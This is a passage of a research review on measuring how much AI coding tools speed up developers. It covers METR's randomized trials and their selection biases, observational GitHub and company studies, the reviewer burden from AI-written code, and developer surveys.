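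Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours with AI. Without AI, nine would still take 2 hours each, but the tenth would take 20. Doing all ten takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speedup of 1.9x. If she withholds the tenth task, the trial will find no speedup.

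Even if she submitted the tenth task, METR's method would on average give a speedup of only 1.26x, because it averages percentage changes and counts each task equally regardless of length. But the tenth task may be a Cadillac task that she took on only because of AI, and may be worth much less than 20 hours of her ordinary work.

The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse, because it left developers with less compensation for doing tedious tasks by hand. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut the pay in the same trial that introduced newer tools, so the data cannot separate the two effects. The first trial may also have had some of this selection. One of its developers said afterwards that he would be unlikely to join another trial because he didn't want to give up AI for half of his work.

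Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned tasks that were going slowly, the ones they finished without AI were unusually quick, which makes AI look less useful than it was. Adjusting for the forecasts removes only part of this bias, because it cannot account for difficulties nobody foresaw.

The effect of running agents in parallel is harder to predict. While an agent worked on one task, the developer often did something unrelated, and some found it hard to decide how much time to record. Recording the whole period made AI seem slower than it was, while recording only the time spent typing prompts made it seem faster, because that left out the time spent returning to the task and checking the result.

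Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI. The times understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests and documentation with it, and overstate the benefit if their code was worse.

METR concludes that its estimate is likely a lower bound on the speedup for these developers. That conclusion depends on the developers' expectations being at least partly right. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save time, but it slowed them down, and most of them kept using Cursor anyway. Developers might therefore refuse to work without AI because it makes the work easier or more enjoyable, even if it doesn't make it faster. There is some evidence that expectations were informative by the time of the repeat, since TFD found larger savings on tasks where developers had predicted large ones.

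TFD also roughly adjusts for the missing data. If half of the tasks and developers are missing, and those would have shown savings near the top of the range in the data, the overall result would be about 20% less time, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour large speedups, and doesn't offer this as a best guess. Even this figure could be too low if the missing tasks include many like the one that would take 20 hours by hand, because the calculation assumes that missing tasks resemble submitted ones.

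METR believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. I also think this is likely, because the known selection problems seem to push the estimate down consistently. But the size of the speedup is very uncertain. Some participants claimed very large speedups, but participants' own estimates in the first trial were about 39 percentage points too optimistic on average.

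### Better designs

METR lists several ways to continue the research, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. These would address the problem because people are more likely to give up AI for a few well-paid days than for half their work over several months. But they would cost more and could miss the gains from reorganising weeks of work around agents.

Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks. Nobody could then save particular tasks for days when AI was available. But METR expects even more people to refuse a trial in which they might lose access to AI completely, and the result would be less precise.

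METR could also give everyone the same task. This would stop participants from choosing what to submit, though they could still refuse to work without AI. But it would lose the best feature of the original trial, which was that people did real work on code they knew. The result would also depend heavily on how well the chosen task suited AI.

*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a version that doesn't need a new group working without AI. Researchers would estimate once how long each task takes without AI, then time people doing it with each new model. For example, building a basic JavaScript interpreter might take 80 hours without AI. With 50 tasks that take an average of one hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost around $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as AI research. This is cheap enough to repeat often, but any error in the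 original estimate carries over to the result. If the interpreter would take only 40 hours without AI, the measured speedup for that task would be twice the true one.

METR's remaining ideas are to study records of how people use AI, ask better survey questions and test what agents can do alone. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack random assignment.

METR has since piloted the fixed-task design in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. METR published the pilot in November 2026 as a research note, which gets less review than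 its full reports.

The pilot avoids several of the repeat's problems. No participant had to work without an AI model, and none could choose their task. The pilot counted only active human time, which makes it easier to handle agents that run by themselves. The task is also much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in a web browser. But it is a single task with a clear measure of success, and agents may be unusually good at tasks like that.

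The 1.8x is also a speedup over an earlier model, not over working without AI. METR could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results to track progress on this task. To calculate the speedup over working without AI, it would still need to time at least one group of people doing the task that way.

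## Who gains more and who gains less

Average effects can hide large differences between people and between tasks. Studies often divide developers into juniors and seniors, but those labels can mix general programming experience with familiarity with a particular codebase. An engineer with twenty years of experience who has just joined an AI company is senior but doesn't yet know its codebase. Practice with the AI tool and the kind of task can also matter. The same person might save hours on a plotting script and no time on a subtle bug in a training run.

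### Juniors and seniors

Some early research on generative AI found that beginners gained most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study of customer-support workers in which AI raised productivity by 14–15% on average and by 34% for novices. The Microsoft field experiment suggests the same pattern for programmers using autocomplete. Cui and colleagues divided Microsoft's developers into two groups in three separate ways, and each time estimated how much Copilot raised each group's weekly pull requests.

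| Basis for the split | Rise in the lower group | Rise in the higher group | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Job level | 40% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Pull requests before the trial | 33% | 24% | 0.65 |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. If time at the company made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 26 percentage points or more about a fifth of the time. The 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly 67 points in favour of newer staff to 15 points in favour of longer-serving staff.

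Newer staff were also more likely to try Copilot and to keep using it. By the end of the study period, 82% of them had tried it, compared with 72% of longer-serving staff. This could exaggerate the gap in estimated benefit, because the estimates count people as users from the day they first try the tool, even if they soon give up. Cui and colleagues also compared everyone offered Copilot with everyone not offered it, whether or not they used it. The gap is statistically significant in that comparison, with a 15% rise for newer staff and a 5% fall for the others, but it reflects differences in uptake as well as differences in benefit.

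There were weak signs of the opposite pattern in Google's trial. Paradis and colleagues predicted that senior engineers would gain more, and the estimated time saving did grow with job level, but the trend was very weak (p = 0.706). The estimated saving differed more by how much engineers normally code. It was about 35% for those who code at least five hours a day and about 13% for the rest. Paradis and colleagues suggest that frequent coders are better at checking and editing AI's output. This gap could also be chance, since its standard error is as large as the estimate. None of the participants knew the code they were given, so familiarity with it cannot explain either pattern.

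Both trials were too small to show whether juniors or seniors gain more. The difference between the effects in two halves of a sample has about twice the standard error of the average effect. Detecting a difference between juniors and seniors as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect.

### AI-written code on GitHub

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study without random assignment, analysed over 30 million commits to open-source Python projects by about 160,000 developers, 100,000 of them in the United States. The data run from 2019 to 2024, so they mostly predate coding agents.

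GitHub doesn't generally record whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code, so Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the difference. They began with functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description alone, which made it less likely to copy the human programmer's style. The classifier learned from these matching human and AI functions. Given a random pair of functions, one human and one AI, it rates the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. It is somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots.

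By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%. To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's commits across quarters, adjusting for trends that affected everyone. Going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Senior developers accounted for all of this increase. Their commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers, who used AI more, showed no significant change.

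Senior developers also accounted for nearly all of the increase in new combinations of software libraries (packages of ready-made code). Daniotti and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helped these developers move into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

An earlier version of the paper, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), tested the classifier on code from the years before AI coding tools. Any of that code labeled as AI-written must be a false alarm, and these false alarms had no relationship with output. But the same version states that the design "is not optimized for identifying causal effects". A developer who starts an exciting new project might write more code and use more AI for it, even if the AI saves no time. On the other hand, errors by the classifier probably make the estimated effect too small.

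The GitHub and Microsoft studies measure experience differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Daniotti and colleagues use years on GitHub, while one of the Microsoft splits uses years at the company, with a cutoff somewhere between two and four. A programmer with fifteen years on GitHub who recently joined Microsoft would be experienced by the first measure and a newcomer by the second. AI might therefore help most when an experienced programmer works on unfamiliar code. That would fit the hints from Google's trial and the slowdown among METR's open-source developers, who knew their projects extremely well. It fits less well with the Microsoft split by job level, where juniors also seemed to gain more, and none of these studies tested it directly.

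The wider literature is no more consistent. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, cites five studies in which junior developers benefited more. Its findings for senior developers range from benefits that only they received to a fall in productivity.

### Practice with the tool

People might need time to learn how to use an AI tool well, but the field experiments at the three companies can't show whether practice helped. When Cui and colleagues compared developers who adopted Copilot with everyone else, they found that adopters' pull requests rose by about 2% in the first three months and by about 11% after that. When they used only the random offers of Copilot, they estimated a rise of about 32% in both periods, with standard errors of around 20 points.

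In Google's trial, engineers who already used AI for more parts of their work saved slightly more time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.235). All participants had received up to half an hour of training, and Paradis and colleagues suggest the features may have been so easy to use that further practice added little. METR's first trial seemed to show an advantage for very experienced Cursor users until one developer corrected his record. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* describes the effect of tool experience across four studies as neutral to mostly positive.

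Practice may help more with agents than with autocomplete, because users have to learn which jobs to delegate, how much to explain and when to stop a failing attempt. The most practised users are the hardest to study, and METR's repeat trial probably missed many of them.

### The kind of task

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a study of 20 programmers in which Barke and colleagues distinguished two ways a programmer can use the same AI tool. In acceleration, programmers know what they want and use AI to get there faster. In exploration, they are unsure and use it to survey their options. Acceleration mostly saves typing, while exploration could save hours of reading documentation, or waste hours if the AI suggests a bad approach.

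The best data on how the effect varies between tasks come from METR's repeat trial. TFD uses a regression to estimate AI's effect separately for tasks that developers had forecast would take at least an hour less with AI and for all other tasks. AI reduced the time by 12% on the first group (a speedup of 1.14x) and by 5% on the second (1.05x).

Developers probably expected too much even on the first group of tasks, because a 12% reduction saves an hour only if the task would otherwise take more than eight hours.

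TFD's comparison is exploratory. A first attempt used the raw difference between the forecasts and gave odd results. TFD then chose the one-hour cutoff partly because higher cutoffs seemed to widen the gap. Choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the gap, and TFD doesn't report how uncertain the gap is. The cutoff also mixes how well a task suits AI with how long the task is, because nobody can expect to save an hour on a 40-minute job.

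TFD also estimated how much the effect varied between developers. Each person contributed only about 14 tasks on average, roughly half of them with AI, so separate speedup estimates would mostly reflect luck. TFD instead used a mixed-effects model, which assumes that each developer has their own usual speed and their own benefit from AI, and that these benefits vary around a shared average. The model moves each person's estimate towards that average, and moves it further when the person has fewer tasks or more erratic times. A developer who seemed to save 60% of their time on a handful of tasks might get an estimate of 15%.

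In this model, the average developer took 7% less time with AI, and the developer with the largest estimated benefit took 25% less, a speedup of 1.33x. That top estimate is far below the speedups some participants reported, but TFD presents it only as a description of the trial data, which exclude some developers and tasks.

### Experts and familiar code

Experts working on their own code may gain least, because they are already fast and the AI lacks much of what they know. For example, a maintainer might fix a bug in 20 minutes but need 25 to explain it to an AI and check the result, so AI slows her down to 0.8x her usual speed. A newcomer might need two hours to find and fix the same bug, or one hour with AI, a speedup of 2x. METR's first trial supports this argument, because AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with.

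The counter-argument is that agents change which skills take up the time. If an agent writes an entire feature, the person mainly has to specify it, notice mistakes and decide whether the result is good enough, all of which experts should do faster. The maintainer might see in five minutes that an agent has put a new feature in the wrong place, while the newcomer might build on it for a week before finding out. Daniotti and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that senior developers interpret AI-written code and spot its errors more quickly.

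Both arguments can be true, but of different tasks. The first applies to short jobs that an expert can do almost from memory, and the second to jobs that would take even an expert days but are much quicker to check.

There is little evidence on agents. In METR's repeat study, the estimated time saving was larger for returning developers than for new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and less mature projects. If familiarity with a large, old codebase were still the main obstacle to saving time, the new recruits should have gained more. But the gap could easily be chance, so it is only slight evidence against that explanation.

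*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. Among people who used these agents three days a week, pull requests rose by a larger percentage for junior engineers and senior managers than for mid-level engineers. This gives some support to both arguments, but managers may write so little code that a few extra pull requests are a large percentage increase. Microsoft did not assign the agents at random, and engineers said they were also taking on different kinds of work, including complex tasks they had put off.

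*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers liked the speed of agents but still cared about software quality, which 67 survey respondents mentioned. They probably check agents' work, then, though this doesn't show that they check it better than novices would. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) cites earlier studies of GitHub, which found that projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests for complex tasks. Expert supervision may matter most on such tasks, but agents may also save experts the least time on them.

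It is also unclear whether better models have changed who benefits. *Vibe Coding* found no study that varied the model generation while holding developer experience and task complexity constant.

### Applying the results to AI researchers

Researchers at frontier AI companies differ from the developers in these studies in several ways. Many are highly skilled and use agents constantly, sometimes with models that aren't yet public. Some maintain code they know thoroughly, while others spend much of their time adapting unfamiliar code for new experiments. Some of these differences raise the speedup and others lower it, so a result for "senior developers" could be too high or too low for these researchers. Studies of people with similar tasks and similar knowledge of the code would be a better match. Even these would leave a gap for elite developers, since Daniotti and colleagues list the effect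 on them as a question for future research.

A company's total gain also depends on which workers gain most. For example, a research team might have equal numbers of juniors and seniors, with a senior's work worth three times as much as a junior's. If AI raises juniors' output by 40% and seniors' by 7%, as the Microsoft estimates suggest, the value of the team's work rises by about 15%. If seniors gain 40% and juniors 7%, it rises by about 32%, even though the average gain per person is 23.5% in both cases.

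## What usage logs and code repositories show

Randomized trials miss people who refuse to work without AI, but those people still leave records of their work. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, stores the history of every public project on it, and companies keep similar records of their private code. AI tools also collect telemetry, which is an automatic record of who uses them and how much. Researchers can combine these records to follow thousands of developers for years. But developers mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI, so these records are also subject to selection effects.

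### How much code agents write

Agents often leave traces in code repositories. Some are listed as author or co-author of their commits. Teams also store instruction files for agents alongside their code, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads. For code without such traces, researchers can train a classifier to recognise AI-written code by its style, as Daniotti and colleagues did for Python functions.

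By early 2026, over 5% of all public commits on GitHub named Claude Code as author or co-author, according to a count by Demirer and colleagues. The true share of commits written with agents must be higher, because this count covers only one agent and misses commits that developers wrote with it but credited only to themselves.

Counting projects gives larger shares, since one trace is enough to include a project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* estimates that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of a coding agent in mid-October 2025. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched files, commits and pull requests again in April 2026. They found traces in 26% of about 128,000 older projects and 72% of about 13,000 projects started after late August 2025.

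The 72% probably overstates how common agents are in new projects. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). A new project had about seven months to reach those minimums, which is much easier with an agent. Many of the new projects also build tools for agents, so their developers are unusually likely to use agents themselves.

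A trace of agent use in a repository can reflect anything from one experiment to constant use. Robbes and colleagues found that, among projects with both instruction files and commits attributed to agents, agents helped with more than a fifth of commits in 52% of newer projects and 26% of older ones. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that commits made with agents are larger than those people make alone, so agents' share of commits may understate their share of the code.

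*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI. By the end of the study period, 17% of their pull requests had traces of AI-written code. The share may be very different for the code that AI companies use to train their best models, which is mostly private.

None of these shares is a speedup, so researchers have to estimate the effect on output separately.

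### Estimating an effect without random assignment

The simplest way to estimate AI's effect is to compare people's output before and after they start using it. But output can change for other reasons, such as a new project with many easy tasks. Difference-in-differences adjusts for changes that affect everyone by comparing the change in AI users' output with the change over the same period among people who haven't started using it.

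Suppose one group of developers starts using an agent in March and another group waits until June. Between February and April, the first group goes from 20 pull requests per person per month to 30, or 1.5 times as many. The second group goes from 10 to 12, or 1.2 times as many. If the first group's output would also have grown by a factor of 1.2 without the agent, it would have reached 24. The estimated effect is therefore 30/24 = 1.25x.

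The first group was twice as productive to begin with, but this doesn't bias the estimate as long as both groups' productivity would have grown at the same rate without the agent. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the growth rates matched before March, but they can't observe how the first group would have done without the agent afterwards. If that group started using the agent because a busy project had just begun, the estimate will be too high.

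When people start using AI tools at different times (staggered adoption), many standard methods use earlier starters as part of the comparison group for later ones. If the gains of people who started in March are still growing when others start in June, these methods subtract that growth from the June group's gain, and the estimate is too low. Newer methods compare people only with those who haven't started yet.

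### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave staff a year to double engineers' productivity using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

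Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This is only a before-and-after comparison. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a smaller gain of 1.46x at the level of AI use in April 2026 by comparing each developer with their own past output and with colleagues in the same month. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* reports a similar gain, with roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when Microsoft engineers used AI most.

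About 12 percentage points of the 46% gain came as soon as developers started using AI. The rest grew as they accumulated AI-written code. This could mean that developers improve with practice, but productive developers also accumulate AI-written code faster, so higher productivity may be partly a cause of the accumulation.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. The figures below average over all the months after a developer started using AI, including the first few, so most are lower than the 46% for April 2026.

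| Method | Average rise in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Adjusts only for a single company-wide change after June 2025 | 42% |
| Compares developers within the same calendar month | 22% |
| Compares AI users only with people who haven't started (first version) | 18%, not significant |
| Compares AI users only with people who haven't started (second version) | 14%, not significant at the 5% level |

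He, Agarwal and colleagues argue that the last two methods understate the effect. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, and these methods attribute the company-wide part of the rise to the time period instead of AI. The comparison group also had some exposure to AI, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. But if other changes at the company caused the company-wide rise, the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

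Early adopters were much more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. Comparing developers with their own earlier output removes this difference, and their output was not rising before they adopted AI. The comparison can't rule out that some developers made other changes to how they worked in the same month.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. AI tends to write longer code, which could hide some splitting, but the number of files in each pull request didn't fall either.

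Developers also worked on slightly more days, about 15 a month instead of 14. He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the total gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so the growth was not concentrated in routine maintenance. However, this classification relies on pull request titles, which AI often writes. These checks make it unlikely that developers simply gamed the target, but they don't show what the extra code was worth.

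He, Agarwal and colleagues describe their results as an "upper envelope", meaning that most companies should expect less. The company they studied was young, enthusiastic about AI, and set no limit on spending. Its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which is still small compared with an engineer's salary.

Much of its code was also new. Starting to use AI raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not explain the larger increase. The estimated gain did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers.

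### From code to finished software

Doubling the number of pull requests may not double the amount of useful software. Demirer and colleagues tracked the effect of AI from lines of code to finished releases, using public GitHub activity and confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with someone similarly active on the same date a year earlier. This keeps people who secretly use AI out of the comparison group, but anything else that changed after adoption in 2025, and not in 2024, could look like an effect of the tool.

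They estimated separate effects for autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The totals below are the sums of these three effects.

| Output | With all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The 2.8x for commits is the source of the widely reported 180% increase, which is the sum of a 36% increase from autocomplete, 109% from agents working alongside developers and 34% from agents working alone. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole increase.

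The figures also give every developer equal weight, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% increase, just like going from 50 to 100. For the most active quarter of developers, the three effects are 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to 90%. That is probably a better estimate for full-time engineers at AI companies.

People might adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would make the tool's effect look larger than it is. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Adopting GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no clear lasting effect. After people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits rose by a lasting 23%. Some of that rise could be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is a rough upper limit on how much this bias could add. A bias of that size is too small to explain the rise in commits after people adopted agents,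 but it is a reason to treat the smaller effects with caution.

The fall from 17.3x to 1.3x could happen because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues model this with a formula. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

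Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily output from the previous stage and human effort can stand in for each other. θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one. The values that best fit the data on autocomplete are σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, so ρ is −3.

Autocomplete users wrote 3.28 times as many lines of code, and this formula predicts that they would therefore change 1.54 times as many files. Applying the formula again for each later stage predicts 1.09 times as many releases, close to the measured 1.10. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase the next stage's output by only 59%, because human effort would limit it.

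The formula fits well, but with two adjustable numbers it could also fit a smooth decline that had other causes. Wordier code would also inflate the figures for the first stages, though Demirer and colleagues think this matters less for autocomplete because developers accept or reject each suggestion. Agents increase commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, presumably because they help with those stages directly. As agents take over more of the later stages, the gap between code and releases may shrink.

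The effect on releases is uncertain. Among developers who adopted agents that work alongside them, releases rose 29% for Claude Code users but about 1% or less for users of Copilot's agent and Codex. These groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the tools. The study also followed developers for only about 30 weeks, so it may have missed later releases that came from the extra code.

App store data show a similar pattern. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't rise either. The extra apps might be worse, or people might not have any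 more time to find and use new apps than before.

App downloads are a poor measure of the value of research software, since a tool that helps five researchers train a better model could be very valuable. But AI research also proceeds in steps, from code to experiments to findings to better models. A large increase in code could likewise lead to smaller gains at each later step, and none of these studies measured those steps.

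### Practice, better models and lasting effects

The gains from agents grow over time, but it is unclear how much of this comes from better models and how much from practice. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such growth, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice. He, Agarwal and colleagues couldn't separate the two. When they tested a date in August 2025 on which no new model was released, they found as large an apparent effect as for the real releases, because AI use was rising steadily throughout.

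Gains from earlier tools did not always last. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it. They dated adoption from the first Cursor instruction file in each project. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, their commits rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

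The effects on the code lasted longer. Warnings from a program that scans for likely defects rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%. He, Miller and colleagues also found that projects with more warnings and more complex code added less code later, so later slowdowns may have offset some of the early speedup from AI. This conflicts somewhat with the experiment by Borg and colleagues, in which developers extended AI-written code as quickly as other code. But that experiment used a small application and one round of changes, while these problems may take months to accumulate.

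An instruction file shows only that someone on the project tried Cursor, so the other contributors may never have used it. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Both problems would make Cursor's effect on output look smaller than it is. The study is therefore weak evidence about newer agents that a whole team uses every day.

Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor gives a more favourable result for companies. In a summary on Cursor's website, Schulz reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Cursor has an interest in this figure, although Sarkar works at the University of Chicago. A new default also reaches people who would not have sought out an agent, which should reduce selection effects among individual users. According to LeadDev, the study covers tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organizations and found no increase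 in the rates at which they fixed or reversed changes.

Some of the 39% may have come from new contributors. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* notes that only 76% of the agent's users were software engineers. If designers begin making small code changes themselves, a company will merge more pull requests even if its engineers are no faster.

### The burden on reviewers

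At the company that set out to double its output, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had roughly twice as many pull requests to review.

The company coped mostly by giving review work to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests still took around 20% longer than others to go from their first human review to being merged or closed, after adjusting for size.

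This extra work could inflate the estimated gain from AI. Developers who don't use AI are the comparison group, and if they spend more time reviewing their colleagues' AI-written code, they will write less code themselves.

Code quality showed no sign of a sudden fall. The share of pull requests merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a merge is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people read the code, and subtle defects can take longer than two weeks to appear.

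The pattern is less clear at organizations that develop AI. In the public projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same as before agents arrived. They typically reviewed AI-written pull requests at a rate about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people whose work gets less review. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

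## Surveys of developers and researchers

Code repositories record what developers produced with AI, but not how they would have worked without it. Developers can estimate this in surveys. METR's survey from February to April 2026 is probably the most useful so far, because it separates speed from value and measures value in three ways. Stack Overflow, Google and JetBrains run much larger surveys, but these mostly show whether developers think AI helps, not how much.

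### METR's 2026 survey

METR analysed answers from 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them mainly through GitHub, university and conference directories, X, and its own staff and their professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, though METR staff and their contacts were far more likely to participate. About 70% of participants received a payment, which averaged $200.

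Participants had programmed for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject more than most, or have unusual views, so the results may not apply to technical workers in general.

METR asked each person to estimate AI's effect in four ways:

- **Speed:** how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI.
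- **Value, in months:** how long they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month".
- **Value, in people:** if their team had to replace them with equally skilled and knowledgeable people who had no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- **Value, as a fraction:** what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

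"Value" meant whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents who would have needed two months without AI to match the previous month's work were meant to say that they would have produced half the value without it.

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR expected the speed answer to be highest, because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick. But it didn't expect the differences between the value questions. The months and fraction questions should give equivalent answers, but their results differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people lose time when they divide up work, but didn't clearly find this. Some of the range from 1.4x to 2x therefore probably comes from how the questions were worded.

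METR also asked one of the value questions about the past and future. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

The figure for March 2025 is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time. But AI was slowing those developers down, so the match shows only that people's beliefs about early 2025 are consistent with one another.

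### Checks on the answers

METR gave each response points for signs of careless or confused answers, and removed 10 of the 359 responses for having too many. For example, a respondent got three points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models, which is impossible because the agents run on language models. Respondents also got three points if their answers implied both that AI helped them and that it held them back. The most common problem was a breakdown of the working week that added up to far more than 100%. A stricter or looser cutoff would barely change most of the results, although the median for speed is more sensitive to it.

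People who gave a high answer to one value question tended to give high answers to the others, so it is unlikely that they were answering at random, though the correlations were only moderate. But someone who overestimates AI's help will probably do so on every question, and METR points out that respondents could have guessed that it would compare their answers.

METR looked in detail at the responses of the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work that two of them had done with AI, and was confident that both had overstated the change in value. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. These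 checks are informal and cover only the most extreme answers, so they don't show how accurate a typical answer of 2x is.

METR also asked how much of their salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. If people's pay matches the value of their work, that answer fits the bottom of the 1.4x to 2x range. Losing AI would remove 29% of the work's value if AI had made it 1.4 times as valuable (1 − 1/1.4), and 50% if AI had made it twice as valuable.

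METR considers this weak evidence, for several reasons. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to guess salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and some respondents said they would give up more than their whole estimated salary. Most of the value of employees' extra output also goes to their employers. Some people might pay to keep AI because it makes their work more pleasant.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group it studied. They knew about the earlier finding that developers overestimate AI's help, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or too far. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If it is right, the other respondents' answers are probably too high. If the difference comes from the kind of work, the staff's answers could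 be accurate and give no reason to doubt the others.

Reported gains were higher among people who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups. Practice could increase the benefit, but people who benefit more also have more reason to use AI.

### Large developer surveys

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that over 80% said AI had increased their productivity and 59% said it had improved their code. Only 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", while 30% trusted it a little or not at all.

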